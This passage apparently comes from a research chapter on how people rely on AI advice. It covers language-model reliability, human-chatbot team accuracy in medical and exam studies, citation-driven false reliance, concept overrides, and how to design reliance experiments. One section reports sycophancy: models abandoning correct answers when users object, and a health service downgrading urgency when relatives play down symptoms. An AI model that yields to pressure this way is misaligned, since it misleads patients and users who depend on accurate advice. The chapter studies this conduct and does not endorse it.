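Most of the experiments described so far used a machine with one fixed job. The flight simulator's program monitored gauges, the contrast detector answered yes or no, and the sparrow model chose between two species. People now often get advice from language models, which generate text in reply to whatever a user types and can often read pictures too. A language model can also give reasons for its answer, and the answer can change when the user rewords the question or objects. Misuse and disuse still occur with these models, but several assumptions behind the older experiments no longer hold.

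### Learning how reliable a model is

In the flight simulator studies, the experimenters set the program's reliability, and an operator had little else to learn about when it would fail. A language model's reliability, by contrast, varies from task to task in ways that are hard to guess.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

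Much of that fall may be simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Where the errors occurred matters more to a user. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. Someone who knew only the 97% figure would probably trust the model too much with pictures and too little with text.

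The exam isn't a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so models probably fail less often on easy questions in general than on the exam. They also chose questions on which a model's failure would look absurd, and a person who checks is most likely to catch errors of that kind.

Errors can also cluster where they do the most harm. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about respiratory illness. All three answered many questions accurately and safely but also made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases.

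Which questions a model gets wrong also depends on how they are presented. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave 15 models the same 2,365 easy science questions in 32 formats, which varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. It scored how consistently the same questions were hard for each model, where 1 means that the hard questions were the same in every format. No model scored above 0.65 based on a single format, so at least a third of the variation in which questions a model got wrong was specific to the format or random. Even accurate models could be inconsistent.

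A user who has noticed which questions a model gets wrong may therefore have learned something about her own phrasing. People struggled to learn two-part rules even in the Marvin game, where the same object always looked the same.

Lee and See's idea of functional specificity already covers machines whose parts differ in reliability. But an operator can see where each gauge begins and ends, while the user of a language model has to guess which tasks are alike. Users can more easily learn where an image CBM is reliable, because its concepts have names and the same photograph always produces the same values.

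### The same model with different users

The contrast detector gave the same answer about a photograph no matter who was looking at it, so its designers could measure its accuracy without recruiting participants. A chatbot's answer depends on what its user types, and two recent experiments show how much this matters.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, named the conditions they thought relevant, and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

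When the models received the full scenario on their own, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were less than 34.5% for conditions and less than 44.2% for level of care. These people were no better at choosing the level of care than people without a model, who had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition and so named one in between 45% and 48% of cases.

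Information got lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had left something out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later.

Users were then little better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were right.

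The 60-point gap on conditions probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as right if it named any relevant condition, and people listed only 1.33 on average. A model that lists several has more chances of including a right one. The gap of about 12 points on the level of care is a fairer comparison, because everyone had to choose exactly one level.

People leave out important details in other fields too. In a small study in *LexPilot* (2026), 16 students read about real civil cases for two minutes each and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. Students without legal training wrote messages almost as long as the law students' but included 68.1% of the details that experts considered essential, compared with 86.6% for the law students.

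Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. A test that gives a model the complete scenario leaves out the questioning.

### ChatBench

The other experiment, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), used questions with a single right answer. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of language models. They answered some questions alone and others with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues used data from this experiment for their calculations about overlapping evidence, described earlier. The table gives the results for people who could use the chatbot straight away.

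| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Person alone | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

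Teams using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone in every subject except moral scenarios. Teams using Llama were about as accurate as the model alone in maths and physics, and much more accurate on moral scenarios.

On average, GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama alone, but teams using GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than teams using Llama. The difference between the teams fell to 5 points when people first answered each question themselves. The pass-through, meaning the share of the accuracy gap between the models that remained between the teams, was therefore about 0.36 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. In Kong and colleagues' figures for the same experiment, the gap between the models was only 9.7 points, which gave a pass-through of about 0.6. The estimate evidently depends a lot on which answers are counted as the model's.

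The answer format alone can greatly change a model's accuracy. GPT-4o got 85% of the high school maths questions right when it could reply freely and 49% when it had to reply with a single letter. Llama got 88% of the elementary maths questions right with free replies and 43% with single letters.

To find out why people did worse than the model, Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a person using the model got a question wrong that the model always got right alone. Over 300 of these conversations were with GPT-4o. It gave the right answer in only 36% of them, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Only about a third of these errors could therefore be disuse, because in the other conversations the person never received the right answer. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first message did not closely restate the question, and sometimes it left out information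 needed to solve the problem.

The experiment may overstate how often this happens, because participants could not copy and paste. Outside the experiment, someone who wants to know if an email is fraudulent can paste it into a chatbot, although someone with a headache still has to describe it.

Users can also make a model more accurate. On some questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time, the person using it reached the right answer. In nearly half of those conversations, the model itself gave the right answer, apparently because of how the person asked.

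For a chatbot, p in the formula T = p·r + (1 − p)·s therefore has to be the accuracy of the advice that people received, which researchers can measure only by testing the chatbot with people. If they use the model's benchmark score instead, they will mistake bad advice caused by an incomplete question for disuse. CBMs have a milder version of this problem, because the label's accuracy after overrides also depends on who makes the overrides.

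Simulated users are no more reliable here than simulated corrections. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their performance on a scenario had no visible relationship to real people's performance. Chang and colleagues did better by training a simulator on real conversations, which raised the correlation between its accuracy on each question and real users' accuracy from about 0.4 to about 0.64. However, they had to collect data from people first.

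Both experiments used models from 2024, and Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October of that year. Models are now much better, and one that asked about missing symptoms could close some of the gap. A larger trial of a newer model, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 and has finished. According to Veeva's listing, it compares people who use the language model DeepSeek with people who use a search engine and with the model alone. Its results are not yet available, so it is unclear how much newer models narrow the gap.

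### Advice that comes with reasons

The contrast detector indicated whether a soldier was present, without giving reasons. Some older aids also displayed a confidence rating, which a user could eventually compare with the aid's record. A language model can give a fluent explanation and cite sources, and the user has to judge whether these support the answer.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first answered alone and then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites what it finds. They rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

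Physicians working alone were right on 70.8% of the 736 decisions, and on 82.6% after seeing CORA's answer. The published counts are also enough to calculate their accuracy separately for CORA's right and wrong answers.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right at first | Physicians right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

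CORA was right on 87.5% of the decisions, so the teams were about 5 points less accurate than the system alone. As in the sparrow study, right answers helped people about as much as wrong ones hurt them, and the overall gain came mostly from right answers being seven times as common.

The citations seemed to make a large difference when the physician and CORA disagreed. The next table covers the decisions where only one of them was right at first.

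| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It made sense for physicians to look for a supportive citation. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But physicians treated a supportive citation as a reason to agree whether CORA was right or wrong, and they gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

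Physicians could also have followed CORA more often. When no citation seemed supportive, CORA was still right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in the table, yet physicians mostly kept their own answers. Always siding with CORA would have raised their overall score, but they would have lost every right answer that CORA disagreed with.

The percentages make the effect of citations look more certain than it is. Only 48 decisions involved a wrong answer from CORA and a physician who was right at first. The physicians also rated the citations themselves. They were instructed to judge the citations separately from the answer, but those CORA had already persuaded may still have rated its citations more generously. An experiment that randomly assigned convincing and unconvincing citations would settle this.

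Bansal and colleagues' randomised experiments with reviews and law school questions suggest the same, since explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The tone of an answer may have a similar effect. One participant in the medical chatbot study justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

In a CBM, the list of concepts serves as the argument. Checking a concept against a photograph is easier than checking a citation, which a physician has to read. Even so, seeing fixed concepts did not help people reject wrong sparrow labels.

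### When the user corrects the model

When two people reach the same answer independently, their agreement is evidence that they are right. Agreement between a person and a machine is also evidence, but only if the machine's answer doesn't depend on the person's. A language model, however, may change a right answer because the user objects to it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right 70% of the time and a model 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they are both right on 56 and both wrong on 6, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time (56 out of 62). If the model always changes its answer to match the person's, they agree on all 100 questions but are right on only 70, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

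A model can become more accurate by accepting some corrections. In the same example, the model starts with 24 right answers that she would dispute and 14 wrong answers that she could correct. If it accepts 80% of her right corrections and 30% of her wrong ones, it gains 11.2 right answers and loses 7.2, ending at 84%. If it still accepted 80% of her right corrections but 60% of her wrong ones, it would lose 14.4 right answers and end at about 77%, lower than it started.

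An evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, gives some evidence that other people's opinions can sway a model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) found the service under-rated the urgency of more than half of emergencies. When the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases was more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. For example, if the advice would otherwise have been different in 5% of such cases, this odds ratio would raise that to 38%. The confidence interval is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6.

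This isn't quite the same as accepting a wrong correction, because the opinion was part of the original question and a relative who has seen the patient may know something useful. The result doesn't show how often a model gives up a right answer after a user disputes it.

OpenAI responded that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the service, which is designed for follow-up questions that provide more context (Advisory Board, 2026). A longer conversation may bring out missing symptoms, but it also gives the user more chances to mislead the model. In two conversations, Bean and colleagues saw the model give correct suggestions and then add wrong ones after the user supplied more details.

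A CBM accepts every override, right or wrong, but each override changes only one concept. In the sparrow example, a Savannah sparrow with all three concepts read correctly has a score of 3.6. Wrongly switching off the white throat lowers the score to 2.8 and leaves the label correct, while wrongly switching off the striped chest lowers it to −0.4 and changes the label. The label therefore stays partly independent of the user as long as she changes only concepts with small weights. It loses that independence if she keeps overriding concepts until the label matches her own answer.

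### Does a concept's name mean the same to both?

An operator watching a gauge and a program monitoring it can use the same definition of a malfunction. A person and a model may define a learned concept differently, because the encoder learns whatever pattern best fits its training labels, and leakage can add information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

The sparrow encoder, for example, marked far too many birds as having a striped chest, but its labels were mostly right because f used the graded values. A user who read a weakly positive value as "striped" was probably interpreting it differently from how f had learned to use it.

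People may also disagree about what a concept's name means, as the researchers who annotated the emails sometimes did. For example, the training labels for "time pressure" might include any deadline, while a user applies the term only to threats such as "your account closes today". If she switches the concept off for an email about timesheets due on Friday, she overrides a prediction that was correct under the training definition, and the score falls towards "legitimate" because of a distinction the model never learned.

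The assumption seems most likely to hold for simple visible features and least likely for vague judgements about text. Even with visible features, an encoder can use a value in ways its name doesn't suggest, so agreeing on the definition doesn't guarantee that an override will work as intended.

### Concepts inside a language model

Developers can apply the idea of an override to language models in at least two ways. They can build a concept bottleneck into the model, so that it computes values for named concepts, such as "polite" or "technical", before choosing each word. A few concepts can't carry everything needed to write a sentence, so a model of this kind may also use unnamed values:

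score for each possible next word = contribution of named concepts + contribution of unnamed values

Turning "technical" down changes the first term for every word the model then writes. The unnamed values still affect the text, and if they also carry information about technical language, the override may reduce that language less than the user expects. This is the same problem as leakage in an image model.

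Alternatively, developers can edit an existing model. They look for a feature, meaning a pattern in the model's internal activity that tends to appear with a certain kind of text, and make it stronger or weaker while the model runs. In the simplest version,

new internal state = old internal state + α × feature

where α sets the strength and direction of the change. A person or program usually names the feature after looking at text in which it is active. The name is therefore an interpretation of what the feature does, whereas a CBM's developer chooses the concept's name before training.

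With both methods, an override can change several paragraphs of text, whereas in the sparrow model it changes a single label that is either right or wrong. Turning up "cautious" could add a useful warning but also remove a correct diagnosis. More cautious text shows that the output responds to the override, as a changed label would, but not that a reader would make a better decision.

The email experiment tested concept overrides on text with real users, but its model only classified emails. Being able to override the concepts brought no advantage over only seeing them. This gives no reason to expect a large benefit from overrides on text, but the result may not apply to editing a longer answer written by a model, which is a different task.

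### What carries over

Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when one has good reason not to, affects people who use language models. Physicians abandoned 17 (35%) of the 48 initially correct answers that CORA contradicted. In a different task, clinicians who assessed laryngeal disease with an AI's help abandoned about a quarter of the initially correct answers that the AI contradicted.

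Chanda and colleagues argue that their physicians did not simply defer to CORA, because they kept their right answers about two thirds of the time when CORA disagreed. Giving up the other third was misuse. Disuse was about as common, since the physicians also kept 61 of the 171 wrong answers that CORA could have corrected. Parasuraman and Riley described both problems in 1997.

The study was not a randomised trial. Every physician answered each question twice, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. The second look probably explains little of it, because no physician reached the right answer the second time in the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first. The sparrow experiment did assign people at random, and people with label-only support also did worse than unaided people on the photographs the model got wrong, though the reservations described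 earlier apply.

The finding that teams tend to do worse than a more accurate model alone also holds for language and vision models. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest x-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians diagnosed patients only slightly better with a language model. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the physicians did with or without its help.

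It is harder to judge whether the finding about complacency fails for language and vision models. Participants in the flight simulator became inattentive when they had other tasks and the program watched the gauges for them. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is waiting for the answer and has a reason to read it. A clerk who checks hundreds of automatically written summaries is much more like the simulator participants, and may well become inattentive too if the model is consistently reliable.

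## How should a claim that corrections help the team be tested?

The sparrow and email experiments compared all four kinds of support but used only one level of model accuracy. The blackjack experiment used two levels, but its groups had only 13 people each. A convincing test would vary both the support and the model's accuracy, in groups large enough to detect differences of a few percentage points.

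### The comparisons

Suppose a developer uses people's corrections to retrain a sparrow model's encoder, which raises the model's accuracy from 70% to 90% on a set of photographs. Researchers could randomly assign people to the old or the new model and to one of three kinds of support: the label alone, fixed concepts, or concepts they can override. That makes six groups, and a seventh works without a model. All seven judge the same photographs, so no group gets easier birds.

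| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Label only against no model | The effect of the model's advice |
| Fixed concepts against label only | The effect of seeing the concepts |
| Overrides against fixed concepts | The effect of being able to change them |
| New model against old model, with the same support | How much of the retraining gain reaches the team |

Dividing the last difference by 20 points gives the pass-through for each kind of support. If it is 0.3 with fixed concepts and 0.5 with overrides, the new model raises the team's accuracy by 6 and 10 points respectively. The 4-point difference between these gains is an interaction. Researchers should also report each group's accuracy, since a low pass-through isn't necessarily bad.

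Overriding the model's concepts may help people both by making the label more accurate and by making them look at the bird more closely. To separate these effects, a study could add a group in which each person sees the concepts and label as another participant left them but cannot change them.

Researchers also need to know the model's own accuracy on the same photographs people judged. The blackjack models' accuracy on the hands people played is unknown, so their pass-through is uncertain. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) note in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that researchers often show that a team beats unaided people without checking whether it also beats the model.

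A person alone can be a stronger baseline than the model alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) describes how to compare people alone, people with AI and AI alone when researchers randomise which cases come with advice. In the paper's data, replacing a judge with an algorithm made decisions less accurate.

### What to record

For each photograph, the software should record the model's first label, every concept the person changes, the recomputed label and the final decision. Researchers can then calculate r and s, the team's accuracy when the label is right and when it is wrong. To compare groups, they should sort cases by whether the first label is right, because that label is the same for everyone who has the same model. The recomputed label depends on what each person changed, so sorting by it would compare different photographs in different groups.

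An overall score may not show where a gain comes from. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations added 2 to 4 percentage points to the share of decisions in which people relied on an AI appropriately. But people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), so there was no sign that explanations helped them catch the AI's errors.

For overrides, the two basic figures are the share of wrong concepts that people change and the share of right concepts that they change. Both require a reliable record of what each photograph shows. Bogani and colleagues checked their concept labels by hand and chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible. This made their record reliable but probably made overriding easier than with ordinary photographs.

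Measuring the model's accuracy after participants' own overrides, alongside the team's accuracy, shows how much of the model's improvement carries over to people's decisions. Suppose overrides raise the model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, while the team's accuracy is 83% with overrides and 82% with fixed concepts. The overrides have made the model's labels 10 points more accurate but people's decisions only 1 point more accurate.

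### Telling good advice from bad

When a person and a model agree, it is hard to know whether the person relied on the model. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide alone, show them the model's answer and let them change their own. They look only at cases in which one of the two was right at first and the other wrong, and calculate two figures:

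relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switched to the right answer / times only the model was right at first

relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the person kept the right answer / times only the person was right at first

For example, the dermatology physicians who used CORA switched to its right answer in 110 of 171 cases (a RAIR of 64%) and kept their own right answer in 31 of 48 (an RSR of 65%).

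Researchers need both figures because raising one can lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only highlighted features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

Someone who follows the model in a random 30% of disagreements has an RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. The two figures always add up to 100% when someone follows the model at random, so the amount by which the sum exceeds 100% measures how well a person tells good advice from bad. The physicians' sum was 129%.

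Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 199 people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Half saw only the model's answer, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it.

| | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101.5% |
| Answer with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 108.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high RSR in the first group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the group's RAIR and RSR add up to 101.5%, which suggests that people mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the advice was good. Highlighting raised RAIR, with a borderline p-value of .05. They argue that because RSR didn't fall significantly, people weren't just following the model more often, but their data are compatible with a fall of up to about 10 points.

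Asking people to decide before they see the model's label also reduces misuse, so the results may not apply to people who see the label at once. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found that 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed used this kind of procedure. One solution is to ask a random part of each group to decide first and show everyone else the label immediately.

### Following too seldom or in the wrong cases

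*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, measures how many points each kind of mistake takes off the score. It defines a person's reliance level as how often she ends up with the model's answer when she and the model disagree.

In a made-up example, a person and a model judge 100 photographs of sparrows and agree on 60, of which they get 54 right. They disagree on the other 40. In 30 of these, the bird is in full view, and the model is right 80% of the time. In the other 10, grass hides part of the bird, and the person is right 80% of the time.

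| Who decides | When they disagree, follows the model on | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | None | 68 |
| Model alone | All 40 | 80 |
| Ideal decision maker | The 30 birds in full view | 86 |
| Ideal decision maker who may follow the model only 20 times | 20 birds in full view | 80 |
| Real person | 15 birds in full view and 5 partly hidden | 74 |

The real person scores 12 points less than the ideal. Six of these points are reliance loss, because she follows the model 20 times instead of 30. The other six are discrimination loss, because she follows it on some of the wrong photographs. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the ideal and the better of person and model. That difference is also 6 points here, so both losses become 1.

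This distinction helps decide what to fix. Persuading her to follow the model 30 times, but still at random, would raise her score to 77, while teaching her to choose the right 20 cases would raise it to 80.

Guo and colleagues applied this to the law school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment on explanations. People followed the model somewhat too often, but this caused little of their loss, and most of it came from following the model on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrest and found that people who decided before seeing the model's prediction had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

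Because each law school question is different, the main calculation in effect gives the ideal decision maker hindsight about which answer was right. The discrimination loss therefore includes some loss that no real person could avoid. A more cautious version, which groups similar cases, led to the same conclusions.

### Why a trust questionnaire isn't enough

Questionnaires are cheaper than tracking behaviour, but they predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed an AI's advice. Even a perfect prediction would not show whether the advice they followed was right.

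In the hotel review experiment, trust was almost the same with highlighted words (4.40 out of 7) as without them (4.45), although RAIR differed by 9 points. The students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers and found that researchers most often test calibration by checking whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. People can pass this test by ranking the systems correctly and still overtrust both.

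Trust ratings are still useful for explaining behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question scale whose scores vary with how trustworthy a system is and predict people's intention to rely on it. For a CBM, researchers could also ask participants how many times out of ten the encoder gets each concept right. Comparing their answers with the encoder's real accuracy would measure calibration and functional specificity.

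### Counting everyone

The main analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even people who could override concepts but never did. A hospital that installs a CBM will have such users too, and excluding them can make the rest of the group look better for reasons unrelated to overrides.

Researchers have an understandable reason to drop people who don't use overrides. If 65% of people use overrides and gain 6 points from them, the average gain across everyone is only 3.9 points, and detecting it takes about 2.4 times as many people as detecting a 6-point gain. Researchers can study engaged users better by measuring engagement before assigning anyone to a group. Everyone could do some practice cases with overrides, and the researchers could then compare people who used them during practice across all the groups.

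The same applies to other exclusions. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) treated people as potentially unreliable if they often agreed with the AI at first and then switched to the opposite answer. But the kind of support people get may affect how often they switch this way, so this filter could remove different people from different groups. Attention checks are safer if they come before random assignment and look the same to everyone.

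### How many decisions?

Suppose team accuracy is 79% with label-only support and 83% with overrides, as in the sparrow study. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 7.85 × [T₁(1 − T₁) + T₂(1 − T₂)] / (T₂ − T₁)²

where T₁ and T₂ are the two accuracies and 7.85 is the constant for these levels of power and significance. This gives 7.85 × (0.166 + 0.141) / 0.0016, or about 1,500 independent decisions per group.

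Detecting a 4-point interaction takes about 3,000 decisions per group, because an interaction compares four groups instead of two and the random error in all four adds up. The total therefore rises from 3,000 decisions for two groups to 12,000 for four.

Ten decisions by one person also tell researchers less than ten decisions by ten people, because some people are better at the task than others. A common adjustment multiplies the required number by

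1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, the multiplier is 1.9.

| Aim | Independent decisions per group | People per group, ten decisions each |
|---|---|---|
| Tell 79% from 83% | 1,500 | 285 |
| Detect a 4-point interaction | 3,000 | 570 |

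All seven groups would then need about 4,000 people. Asking each person for 40 decisions instead of 10 would reduce this by only about a third, because the multiplier rises to 4.9.

The sparrow study had about 85 people per group. Bogani and colleagues chose this number to detect an interaction between the kind of support, the bird's species and whether the model was right, not a difference between two kinds of support. Under the same assumptions, the chance of detecting a real 4-point advantage for overrides was about one in three before correcting for multiple comparisons, which lowers it further.

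Standard tools for planning sample sizes can make small samples look sufficient. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* used its software's default effect size to calculate a sample of 230 people for four groups. With two groups, that default corresponds to a difference of half a standard deviation. If people's scores on ten cases have a standard deviation of 17 points, that is 8.5 points, about twice the difference the sparrow study found.

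### Choosing the cases

A larger test should include dozens of photographs that the model labels wrongly, and each person can see a random selection. The sparrow study used only four, and testing 10,000 people on the same four would still reveal little about other errors.

A good model is rarely wrong, so researchers may want to include more of its wrong answers than people would normally see. In the hotel review experiment, the model was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it was only 50% accurate on the reviews people saw. People who saw only its answers were 1.6 points less accurate with its help than without it. If they had used the advice in the same way when the model was 86% accurate, they would have gained about 9 points, assuming their errors were unrelated to the model's.

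Researchers can adjust for this by measuring r and s on the chosen cases and then calculating T with the model's normal accuracy. The adjustment works only if people would treat each label the same way when errors are rarer. This is more plausible if people don't find out how often the model is wrong, as in the hotel review experiment, where participants got feedback only on two practice reviews.

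The test cases must also leave room for people to improve on the model's decisions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed another hotel review experiment, in which the model was so much better than people that even an ideal decision maker gained little by sometimes ignoring it. In a study of house prices, Hemmer and colleagues left more room for improvement by showing people a photograph that the model didn't have. A CBM's users may have a similar advantage if they can see features that none of its concepts cover.

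### Feedback, expertise and time

A test should give participants about as much feedback as they would get when using the model in practice, where feedback is often late or missing. If researchers want to know whether feedback helps, they should assign it at random.

Participants should also resemble the intended users. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used lay people. Lay people are reasonable participants for judging emails, but beginners may gain more from overrides than doctors would.

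Recruiting enough experts is hard. The 12 clinicians in the skin study made 120 decisions, far short of 1,500. Each clinician could judge some cases with overrides and others without, which removes differences in skill between the groups. But what people learn under one condition may affect how they behave under the other.

People with overrides may also spend longer on each case. If they take 40 seconds and the label-only group takes 20, some of their advantage could come from looking longer. Researchers should report time per case along with accuracy, and could ask a second label-only group to study each photograph for 40 seconds.

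### Testing for longer than one session

A test with ten photographs in one sitting can't show how people will use a model after months of practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with how people's behaviour changed as they used an algorithm repeatedly. They distinguish four effects, shown here with made-up accuracies.

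| Effect | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use (83%) against never used (73%) | +10 points |
| Habituation | Long use (80%) against first use (83%) | −3 points |
| Global | Long use (80%) against never used (73%) | +7 points |
| Skilling | Model removed after long use (70%) against never used (73%) | −3 points |

In this example, people become less careful when using the model and worse at working without it. A trial that randomly switched the model on and off for the same people could end up comparing 80% with 70% and show a benefit of 10 points, although people who had never used the model would be only 7 points behind those using it.

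Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the model throughout, giving others no model at all, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Their method assumes the model doesn't change. If a developer retrains the encoder during the trial, researchers would need to keep some people on the old version to separate the effect of the better model from the effect of practice.
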